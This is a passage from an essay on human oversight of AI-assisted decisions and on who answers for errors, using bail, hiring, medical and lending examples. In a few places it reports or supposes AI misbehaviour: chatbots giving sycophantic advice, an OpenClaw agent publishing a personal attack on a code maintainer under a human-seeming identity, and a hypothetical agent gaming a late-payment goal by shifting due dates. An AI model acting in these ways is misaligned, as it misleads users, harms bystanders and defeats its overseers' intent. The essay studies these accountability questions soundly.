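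A larger trial of the same formula in four Utah counties covered 9,855 first arrests. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges were much harsher than the formula. They imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they had not seen the recommendation, and in 46.1% when they had. The published shares imply that total agreement rose from about 42% to about 48%, nearly the same increase as in Wisconsin, where agreement was much higher to begin with. The software's effect shows only in the change in agreement, because the level mostly reflected how harsh the local judges were.

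The Utah judges appear very independent from their override rate. Imai and colleagues explain why these raw figures can't establish whether the judges were right, and they also question using a risk score as the standard. The score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but a judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of being arrested again if released, and bail would cut the risk to 10% for one but leave it at 30% for the other. They get the same score, so a judge who treats them differently will seem inconsistent with the formula, though the judge has a reason to impose bail on only one of them. Loan officers can have similar reasons to override a score. If a smaller loan would turn a likely defaulter into a likely payer, an override counted as wrong may be the best decision.

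Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on courts and conclude that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's results from Kentucky, where the recommendation may have shielded judges from blame, suggest that effects on borderline defendants can be large even when the average effect is modest.

### Following too much and following too little

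Much of the worry about human oversight concerns automation bias, with good reason. An article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also mentions cases in which oversight succeeded, such as British child welfare workers who corrected bad algorithmic advice.

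Other experiments show the opposite problem. Hill cites work from 2015 in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but also work from 2019 in which people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. People have no fixed tendency to obey or resist algorithms, so a lender can't tell from these studies how its own officers will respond.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission, reports the most relevant experiment for lenders and employers. The researchers first had 528 ordinary people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. As job applicants, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As borrowers, they received money that tripled in value and then chose how much to send back to the lender.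 The researchers then trained AI models to predict both results from the applicants' characteristics. A "generic" version, which used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both out.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs. A third of them worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

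The warning made no difference, because participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Participants with an AI earned no more than those without one, though most would have earned significantly more if they had always followed it.

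The generic AI still changed who got chosen. Participants working alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also produced discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. An AI can have this effect even when people mostly ignore it, because its small effects all favour the same group. Suppose people choosing between a man and a woman pick the woman in 520 of 1,000 pairs. If advice switches 50 of those choices to the man, the woman is chosen in 470 pairs and the bias has reversed.

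These professionals would pass a test that measured only overrides. They departed from the AI's advice very often, but doing so neither made them money nor kept the AI's bias out of their decisions. Their own stated preferences about gender and nationality also influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one, so the AI's bias added to theirs. These results explain why two accurate official summaries of the experiment sound so different. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed fair and unfair systems equally and that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

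Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The term fits how rarely participants followed the AI's advice, but it doesn't fit well with the finding that biased advice swayed some of them. The experiment also has weaknesses. The researchers did not test their models on new applicants, so the AI's advice might have been less profitable outside the experiment. Participants earned only about €4 to €6 on average and never learned how their choices turned out, whereas real lenders do get some feedback, though it is slow and incomplete.

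In later interviews, thirteen participants said they saw their role as representing the employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Lenders can easily provide this by telling officers to override when the software has missed a document or mixed up two people. "Use your judgement" doesn't help because it doesn't tell officers what to look for.

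Outside work, people seem more willing to follow an AI's suggestions. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a 2025 UK AI Security Institute trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on topics such as health, careers and relationships. This finding relies on self-reports. Someone who reports following advice to see a doctor may have been planning to go anyway, just as the Wisconsin judge's decision matched a formula the judge hadn't seen.

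Chatbots add another difficulty because they may adapt their advice to the person. *Tailored to you* also cites research by Cheng and colleagues, which found that language models give more sycophantic advice than people do. If a man describes a quarrel with his brother in a way that makes clear he wants to break off contact, and the chatbot endorses the idea, their complete agreement may result from the preference he revealed. The same can happen when an executive asks an AI system to assess a merger and reveals which answer they want. A high agreement rate would then measure how much the system defers to the person. The remedy is to ask for its assessment before revealing a preference.

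### People with AI compared with AI alone

The selective officer did better than the software, and the indiscriminate officer did worse than it but better than an officer with no software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) helps show which result is typical. It pooled more than 100 experiments and compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), or a little over two points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The combinations did better than people alone or AI alone when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people.

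Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger analysis that covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text or produces images. It draws on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. They designed it to update itself, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data.

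| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The average result in both analyses is therefore closer to that of the indiscriminate officer. People do better with AI than without it, but worse than the stronger of the two would do alone. A software company that advertises how much its product improves loan officers has made only the comparison in the first row. The lender also needs the comparison in the second row, which it seldom gets. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis came with a test of the AI by itself.

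The results behind the averages vary widely. Over 90% of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so a lender shouldn't expect its own officers to match the −0.35 figure. Many of the tasks involve creating something, unlike approving a loan. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models. People checked only 30 papers for each stage of the AI agents' work. The benchmark is also slightly unfair, because luck helps determine whether the people or the AI score higher in a given experiment, and the higher score therefore tends to overstate the winner's true performance.

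In the analysis, AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were, and its lead was larger on decisions than on creative work. Results were better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of the task. These are associations across very different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as ideas to test. A lender might divide the work by having software estimate the chance of repayment and an officer check whether the payslips are genuine, instead of having both judge the whole file.

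People also improved more on their unaided performance when the AI's advice came with an explanation. This may be because explanations persuaded them to follow the AI more often, which would raise their scores if the AI is usually right, even if the explanations didn't help them spot mistakes. In the experiment described in *The Parliament Magazine*, people did not learn to reject bad advice from an explanation. To separate persuasion from understanding, a researcher would have to report the switch rate separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

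### What a person's commitment is worth when it lowers accuracy

In medicine, AI can now perform much better than people. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents debate a case like a panel of doctors. The system and human physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference works.

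The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) adds that these cases numbered 304 and that physicians without references scored 22%. On emergency admissions, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, but hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

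The study did not test doctors using the AI, so it doesn't show whether a doctor who reviews MAI-DxO's diagnoses would raise that 83% or lower it. Review improves accuracy only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *ma*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrects, and *m* is the share of its right answers that the doctor replaces with wrong ones.

| AI's accuracy | Gain per 100 cases if the doctor corrects half of its mistakes | Share of right answers the doctor can spoil before the gain disappears |
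|---|---|---|
| 83% | 8.5 | 10.2% |
| 90% | 5 | 5.6% |
| 98% | 1 | 1.0% |

Correcting a diagnosis is also harder than overruling a yes or no, because the doctor has to find the right alternative as well as notice that the AI is wrong. As the AI gets better, a reviewer with a fixed level of skill goes from helping to doing harm, and probably won't notice. If the AI is 98% accurate, a reviewer who corrects half of its mistakes but spoils 3% of its right answers will remember some impressive catches, even though patients would be better off without the review.

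However, accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even when some do more harm than others. Suppose an officer's overrides lead to 15 more bad loans that cost the lender £1,000 each, but prevent five wrongful refusals that would each have cost an applicant £5,000. The number of correct decisions falls by ten, but the total harm falls by £10,000. Ben-Michael and colleagues varied the relative weight of the two kinds of error in their bail data. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable to the formula if an unnecessary demand for bail counted at least 1.63 times as heavily as a missed date. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive, and the formula was not clearly preferable at any value between 0.01 and 100. A lender should therefore estimate how much harm each kind of error does before it concludes that its officers make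 decisions worse.

Accepting less accuracy today can also improve skill later. In a model by Noti and colleagues, a doctor learns to read a test only by using it. They suggest favouring immediate results in emergencies and leaving more room for learning when time is less pressing. This is a good argument for training, and for keeping some people able to work when the system fails. It is a much weaker reason to override an AI that will remain better than the doctor for the rest of the doctor's career, and in either case today's patients bear the loss of accuracy.

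The most common reason for keeping a person involved is that somebody should be answerable for the decision, and this need not reduce accuracy. A person can commit to a decision by adopting the AI's recommendation and answering for having relied on it. Accuracy falls only when the person overrides the AI wrongly. If the lender only wants someone to be answerable, its credit director can adopt the software's decisions as a policy, defend that policy to the board, and reverse any refusal that an applicant shows was a mistake. The lender would then have to stop telling applicants that a loan officer decides.

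If the person affected is owed another person's own judgement, as Susienka believes of a defendant facing life in prison, that judgement must be able to differ from the machine's, and some of the differences will inevitably be mistakes. Accepting those mistakes is reasonable for a life sentence, but most applicants for a £3,000 loan would probably prefer the correct answer. The indiscriminate officer gets ten more applications in every thousand wrong than the software would, and a lender that insists on that officer's review should be able to say how it benefits applicants.

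## Working out who answers for a bad decision

Suppose a credit bureau has recorded a stranger's default against Maya and Tom, who both apply to the lender for a loan. A loan officer reads Maya's file, sees the software's recommendation and refuses the loan. Tom scores below the lender's floor, so the software closes his file without anyone reading it. Each loses a £3,000 deposit on a flat, and both complain.

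Who should answer for a bad decision depends partly on who is asking. In *Beyond the algorithm*, a paper about hospitals, Agyei (2026) separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. One of these can apply without the others. The lender may owe Maya money even though its officer did nothing wrong, and an officer may deserve a reprimand for carelessness that happened to harm nobody.

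### Six questions for an inquiry

1. What did the AI system produce? The inquiry needs the score, the recommendation and any drafted letter as they stood on the day.
2. What did it leave out? The bureau's entry may have carried a different date of birth, which the software's summary dropped.
3. What did the person who signed see and know? What was on their screen matters more than what was in the file.
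4. What could they have changed? This includes whether they had time to look further, and what happened to colleagues who overrode the software.
5. Who designed the process? Somebody set the floor, chose the bureau, fixed the number of files per week and decided that closed files stay closed.
6. What records remain? In practice this comes first, because logs get deleted while people argue about the other five.

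In Maya's case, the officer was careless if the screen showed the wrong date of birth and the officer had ten minutes to read it. If the screen showed only a score of 540 and the word "refuse", the inquiry should turn to whoever designed the screen. Nobody signed Tom's refusal, so his case goes straight to the credit director.

A record made at the time of a decision prevents much of the later argument over who answers for it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose recording who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. Their proposal is aimed at developers of the most advanced AI, but they would ask the same questions of any company that uses AI in its decisions. A lender could hardly write such a record for each of 1,000 loans, but it could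 write one for the floor, which settled 600 of them, and have the software log the rest.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want reviewers to judge the decision rather than its outcome. A surgeon judged only on deaths can improve the figures by refusing the sickest patients, and a loan officer judged only on defaults can do so by rejecting borderline applicants. They add that a record provides only answerability if it cannot lead to a correction, a remedy or a sanction.

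### The responsibility gap

A "responsibility gap" exists when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in a 2004 article about machines that learn. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough and control it. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker gradually loses both abilities, and its operator never had them. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument about autonomous weapons has much the same structure.

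A common reply is that people can be responsible for using something unpredictable. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't know which child it will bite, but is to blame for letting it loose. A lender is likewise responsible for using a model it cannot predict to decide who gets a home loan. On this view, a gap in responsibility remains only where the model did harm even though using it was reasonable, because the lender had tested it properly and watched it closely. There may then be nobody to blame, as when a well-maintained brake fails, but the law can still require somebody to pay compensation.

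Daniel Tigard went further in his 2021 article "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap". In the same year, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that there are four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Their division is more useful than a yes-or-no answer about whether a gap exists. Cases where no one can be blamed are probably rare, and people accept them in other accidents. It is much more common that no one can explain the decision, and compensating the victim does not provide an explanation.

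The responsibility gap that Matthias described does not apply to Maya or Tom. Lenders have known for decades that credit bureaus mix up people's records, so the mistake was easy to foresee however the model learned. If nobody is responsible for what happened to Tom, it must be because of how the lender divided up the work.

### Who could have prevented it

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a precise test of responsibility for processes in which people act one after another. A person is responsible for a bad outcome if, given what others had already done, they could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone did later. There is a responsibility gap when no one meets this test for a bad outcome, and diffusion when more than one person does.

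Their example of a gap does not involve AI. In many US states, a prisoner on death row can escape execution only if a clemency board and the governor both agree. Suppose the board, which acts first, refuses, and the prisoner later proves to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, because the governor might still have refused. Once the board had refused, the governor could not grant clemency. Diffusion occurs, for example, when two factories pollute a river whose fish would die only if both did so. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, and each can blame the other.

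The test gives different answers for Maya and Tom. Assume that every loan needs a person's approval and that nothing later can undo it.

| What happened | Who could have guaranteed the loan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The officer reads the file and refuses | The officer | One person responsible |
| The software closes the file, and nobody may reopen it | Nobody | Gap |
| The software closes the file, the applicant appeals, and a reviewer refuses | The reviewer | One person responsible |
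| The software closes the file, and the applicant doesn't appeal | Nobody | Gap |
| The officer refuses, the applicant appeals, and a reviewer refuses | The officer and the reviewer | Diffusion |

Tom's case is structured like the clemency case. The credit director could have set a lower floor, but an officer might still have refused Tom. Once the floor was in place, no officer could help him. A right of appeal closes this gap only for applicants who use it, so a lender that wants no gaps has to review every closed file without waiting for a complaint. Reviewing only a sample would leave the gap open for everyone outside it.

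It seems wrong that the credit director escapes responsibility. Officers approve 250 of the 400 files they read, so a lower floor would have given Tom a fair chance, but under this definition even a 99% chance of approval would not make the director responsible. There are two ways to hold the director responsible. One is to use another form of responsibility that Jiang and Naumov mention, "seeing to it", which applies to anyone whose action guaranteed the bad outcome. The floor guaranteed Tom's refusal once the bureau had recorded the default. The other is to change the outcome under investigation. If the complaint is that Tom's file never reached a person, the director, acting alone, could have prevented that by removing the floor. An inquiry should therefore examine the process as well as the result.

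The test also handles knowledge poorly. It assumes that people know what others did before them, but not that they know whether a default is genuine. Maya's officer counts as responsible because he or she could have approved the loan, even if nothing on the screen indicated a mistake. The test is good at identifying who had power over the outcome, but whether that person deserves blame depends on the third question in the inquiry.

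A lender can check a five-step process by hand, but long processes are hard to check even with a computer. Ruling out gaps requires showing that, for every set of choices that ends badly, someone had an alternative that would have avoided the bad outcome whatever choices followed. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is Π₃-complete, which means that it has no efficient general solution under standard assumptions. Ruling out diffusion is somewhat easier (Π₂-complete). To their surprise, ruling out both gaps and diffusion at once is also Π₂-complete.

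### Blaming the operator and blaming the machine

A test based on who could last have stepped in tends to single out whoever is nearest the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technical system by putting the blame on a human operator who had little control over it.

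One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open and leaking coolant, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was shut and made the accident worse. They received much of the blame, although someone else had designed the light.

More than 900 people who ran British Post Office branches were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, on evidence from accounting software called Horizon. The software had faults, but courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that could have revealed the faults. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

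The opposite failure is to blame the machine. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) describes this as the mirror image of the moral crumple zone, because blaming the model protects the people and institutions behind it. Singhal focuses on the most advanced models, which people say have "gone rogue", but notes that in 1996 Helen Nissenbaum had already listed blaming the computer as a barrier to accountability.

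Courts rarely excuse signatories who failed to check something they had a duty to check. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research and said he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make cases up. The other had signed the filing without reading the cases. Their excuses failed because either lawyer could have looked the cases up in minutes.

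An officer who says "The system told me to refuse" may be evading responsibility or accurately describing the job. It is an evasion if the officer had the documents, the time and the freedom to decide otherwise. But if the officer had 30 seconds per file and a manager who queried every override, the statement is accurate and gives useful evidence about the manager. Singhal's principle divides the blame sensibly by holding people to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

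### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied. Air Canada refused because its policy, which another page of the website stated correctly, did not allow claims after travel.

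Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, he ruled that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

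A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but its approach is hard to fault. Rivers did not have to find out which employee or line of code had produced the wrong answer. Pintarich argued unsuccessfully that the tax office's letter was a decision, whereas Moffatt claimed only to have been misled. People harmed by an automated message may do better to argue that the organisation was careless than that its message was a binding decision.

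### Workday and the status of a software vendor

Moffatt dealt with the company that ran the chatbot. It is less clear who is responsible when one company supplies the software and hundreds of others use it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and none hired him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination, but none of the employers.

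The American laws he relies on count "any agent of" an employer as an employer. Workday replied that it only sold software. In July 2024, the federal judge Rita Lin held in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024) that employers cannot escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to somebody else, and that Mobley had plausibly described Workday as their agent. She rejected his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had intended to discriminate, but she let his claims of disparate impact proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever anyone intended. Such claims can succeed without identifying a person to blame, so they largely avoid the problem that worried Matthias.

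Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) defends the ruling and tries to define its limits. Lin contrasted Workday's alleged role, recommending some candidates and rejecting others, with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent. Chang's test is how much "decisional weight" the software carries. Under this test, a vendor whose software rejects people before anyone reads their applications is an agent. If the software only recommends, the vendor is an agent when recruiters nearly always follow its recommendations, but not when they treat them as one input among several.

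The difficulty in Chang's argument is that a common-law agent acts subject to the principal's control, but an employer cannot inspect a vendor's secret model. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, and that employers keep this right because they can switch features off, override results or end the contract. That is limited control, though lawyers and doctors also act for clients who could not direct their work in detail.

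The test has the same oddity that Genicot found in the EU ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores. Two employers can use identical software, and the vendor will be an agent only of the one whose recruiters neglect their reading. This matters less here because a vendor that advertises how much reading its product will save recruiters should expect them to stop reading.

Mobley's case has grown since 2024. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over forty to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she again declined to dismiss claims against Workday. The law firm FMG Law says she let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may rely on signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. A partner at another firm, Duane Morris, pointed out that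 this was not a final ruling on the merits.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse permission for wider class claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that employers decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 at all. It also says applicants reported rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence, and discrimination would show in how often each group of applicants got those results. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated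 or that Workday was in fact anybody's agent.

A ruling against Workday will not release the employers from liability. Lin starts from the rule that employers stay liable for work they delegate. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 also bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Jiang and Naumov treat diffusion of responsibility as a fault in a process, since everyone can wait for somebody else to act. But having two companies to sue can help a claimant, and the companies can settle by contract which of them ultimately pays.

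### Missing evidence

Knowing which company is liable doesn't help much if the company cannot find out what happened. According to Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence because the bureau, the model's developer, the cloud provider and the user each hold part of it. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but tend not to log the model version, the prompt, the documents retrieved, the thresholds or any later processing. The supplier may also have replaced the model since, so running Tom's file again in the autumn may not reproduce the score he got in the spring.

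Delay makes it harder to work out who answers for a bad decision. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, because someone like Tom may discover the stranger's default only when another lender refuses him a year later. In the Air Canada case, the crucial record was a screenshot Moffatt had taken, and the airline told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. Most of the 15,000 people in the Workday case have no such screenshot, because nobody shows applicants their scores.

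The lender can settle much of this by contract. Before it buys the software, it can require the vendor to keep old versions of the model and to hand over logs when somebody complains. It can then test the arrangement by trying to reconstruct a few old refusals each month, since it would have to do the same to explain a refusal to a court.

Nguyen and colleagues think some arrangements cannot be repaired in this way. From their papers and interviews, they identified 20 conditions that hinder accountability. One is "nominal responsibility", where the person named as responsible has no authority to intervene. Another is that people who build AI systems have never come across the accountability standards written for them. This condition appeared in 20 interview passages but in none of the papers. An engineer said that a fault in ordinary software can be traced to line 300 of a file, for example,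 but that this isn't possible with a probabilistic system.

Nguyen and colleagues turned the conditions into 20 diagnostic questions and applied them to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In early 2026, an agent built on OpenClaw submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. A volunteer maintainer rejected it, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent used a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 conditions.

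The count overstates how unusual the case is. At least three of the questions, such as whether the AI system is a legal person, would get the same answer for almost any current system, including the lender's. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenClaw is an extreme example, that the interviews came from a project with a different purpose, and that the number of passages does not measure how common a condition is. Their main claim, that accountability in some arrangements is impossible "regardless of effort", holds only while the arrangement stays the same. A changed contract, a clearer division of duties or a new law would resolve most of the conditions on their list. For example, the maintainer's problem would have been much smaller if the agent had been required to show its operator's name.

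### When accountability stays with people

Organisations have so far remained legally liable even when software did nearly all the work. Air Canada could not shift liability to its chatbot, and the Workday dispute is about whether a second company should share it. The risk that AI preparation will leave nobody to sue is therefore small where a solvent company runs the system under its own name, but it is real where the agent is anonymous.

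The accountability of particular people is much more easily lost. It survives if each consequential step, including the design of the process, is the responsibility of someone who accepted that responsibility beforehand, could have changed the step, and can still see what happened. The credit director can be accountable in this way for Tom's refusal without having seen his name. If the lender instead tells Tom that "our loan officers make all decisions", it directs his blame at someone who never had his file.

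The people affected also need enough information to question a decision. Someone who receives a standard letter cannot tell whether an officer considered the case or the software closed it, and will not know whom to ask. The letter should state whether an officer or the software decided the case, where the data came from and who can reverse the result.

On these terms, the bureau answers for the false record. The credit director answers to the board for refusing Tom's application, and for refusing Maya's as well if the officer's screen hid the wrong date of birth. The officer answers for refusing Maya's only if the mistake was visible. The lender has to reconsider both applications immediately, without waiting for the others to agree on their shares of the blame.

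## Choosing which decisions an AI system may make alone

A lender that has settled who is accountable for a refusal must still choose which refusals a person should consider before they are sent. On one view, this choice matters less than it seems, because software never decides alone but only carries out what a person has already committed to by setting rules and limits in advance.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that what looks like an AI agent "deciding" is the result of choices people made earlier. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself. If an agent deletes a company's live database, for example, people set its permissions, designed its training and approved its use. Medsker and Virmani worry that calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from those people.

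The view fits simple automation well. A tenant sets up a standing order to pay £900 in rent on the first of each month. Nobody considers the March payment before it goes out, but it would be odd to say the bank's computer decided to pay it.

### An agent with a goal but no method

Suppose the credit director gives an AI agent the goal of reducing late payments this quarter. The agent is allowed to write to borrowers, move payment dates and offer discounts of up to £200. It moves 3,000 payments due in the last week of the quarter to the first week of the next. Late payments fall and the agent has stayed within its permissions, but the director did not foresee this method and would have forbidden it.

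The tenant could have described every payment in advance, but the director could say only what the agent would not do, such as offer a discount of £201. A rule determines the outcome once the facts are known, whereas a limit allows a range of outcomes, and something still has to choose one.

If a company gives its office manager £10,000 to buy chairs, the seller can hold the company to the order even though no director saw the chairs. In that sense, the company committed itself when it gave the manager authority. But the manager did more than execute a decision, because the manager chose the chairs. Similarly, the director's permissions can bind the lender to the new payment dates and make the director answerable for them, although the agent selected the dates and no person intended them.

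Medsker and Virmani accept something close to this. They also write that agents' actions emerge from training data, objectives, design and live inputs in ways that no individual fully controls. The two claims are compatible only if choosing an agent's permissions is different from choosing its actions.

Since the director cannot foresee what the agent will do, she or he should ask whether the worst result the permissions allow would be acceptable. Small permissions can add up unnoticed: three thousand discounts of £200 come to £600,000. Limits on the total would prevent this, such as a £20,000 cap on discounts or a rule that the agent stops after 50 date changes until somebody has looked at them. The goal needs the same scrutiny. The agent can meet a goal of "fewer late payments this quarter" by moving the dates, which would mostly not help it meet a goal of "more borrowers who are up to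 date in a year".

### Four criteria

The lender has to check whether a decision is **reversible** for the applicant as well as for itself. It also has to consider speed because, as Medsker and Virmani point out, agents can act faster than people can intervene. If an agent wrongly reports a default, a credit bureau may record it and other lenders may cut the borrower's credit limits before anyone notices the mistake.

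The **size of the loss** is the cost of one error multiplied by the number of errors made before somebody stops them. An error that costs £40 per account and affects 20,000 accounts overnight costs £800,000. An officer working by hand might make the same error on 20 accounts before a colleague objected, at a total cost of £800.

A **right of appeal** makes it safer to let software decide, but it corrects fewer mistakes than people tend to assume. Suppose 20 of a lender's 600 automatic refusals are wrong. If five of those 20 applicants appeal and four succeed, only four of the 20 get a loan. Even those four loans will come too late if an appeal takes three weeks and the flats the applicants wanted are taken within one.

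The last criterion is whether the person affected is **owed a human judgement**. Unlike with the other criteria, extra speed or accuracy can't make up for the lack of one. One way to apply this criterion is to ask whether the person would still have a complaint if the software were never wrong. A customer refused a £10 refund probably wouldn't, but a parent who loses custody of a child probably would, for much the same reason that Susienka gives about defendants facing life in prison. People will reasonably disagree about dismissal from a job.

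| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Loss from one error | Useful appeal? | Owed a human judgement? | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a payment date at the borrower's request | Yes, in minutes | A few pounds | Yes | No | Software alone |
| Approving a £3,000 loan | Partly, through repayment | Up to £3,000 for the lender | Rarely needed | No | Software alone, with a cap on total lending |
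| Refusing a £3,000 loan | Yes for the lender, perhaps not for the applicant | Perhaps a £3,000 deposit | Only a fast one | Probably not | Software alone if appeals take a day or two, otherwise a person for the doubtful cases |
| Applying to repossess a home | Hardly, once the family has left | The home | Yes, in court | Yes | A person |

### When a review pays for itself

When no one is entitled to a human judgement on a decision, the lender can work out whether a review is worth its cost. Suppose the software errs in 2% of cases, and a reviewer catches half of these errors but wrongly overturns 0.5% of the correct results. Each review costs £3.

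The reviewer prevents an error in 1% of cases and introduces one in 0.49% (0.5% of the 98% that were right). If an error costs £400, a review saves £4.00 on average by preventing errors and loses £1.96 by introducing them. The net gain of £2.04 is less than the £3 cost of the review, so the review is not worthwhile. If an error costs £4,000, the net gain is £20.40 and the review is worthwhile. A review breaks even when an error costs about £588.

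This balance is very sensitive to how good the software is.

| Software's error rate | Errors prevented, minus errors introduced, per 10,000 reviews | Cost of an error at which a £3 review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51 | £588 |
| 1.5% | 25.75 | £1,165 |
| 1% | 0.5 | £60,000 |
| 0.9% | −4.55 | None, since review adds errors |

Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% raises the break-even point about a hundredfold. A lender that set its review policy two models ago should work it out again, because experiments suggest that people often make an AI less accurate when it is better than they are.

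Review can be worth its cost when it covers only the doubtful cases. Suppose the software flags 100 of every 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and 15 of the 20 errors are among them. A reviewer who reads only these prevents 7.5 errors and introduces about 0.4. At £400 an error, this review saves £2,830 and costs £300. Reviewing all 1,000 files would save £2,040 and cost £3,000. The benefit depends on how well the flags pick out the software's errors, which the lender has to test.

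### What the calculation leaves out

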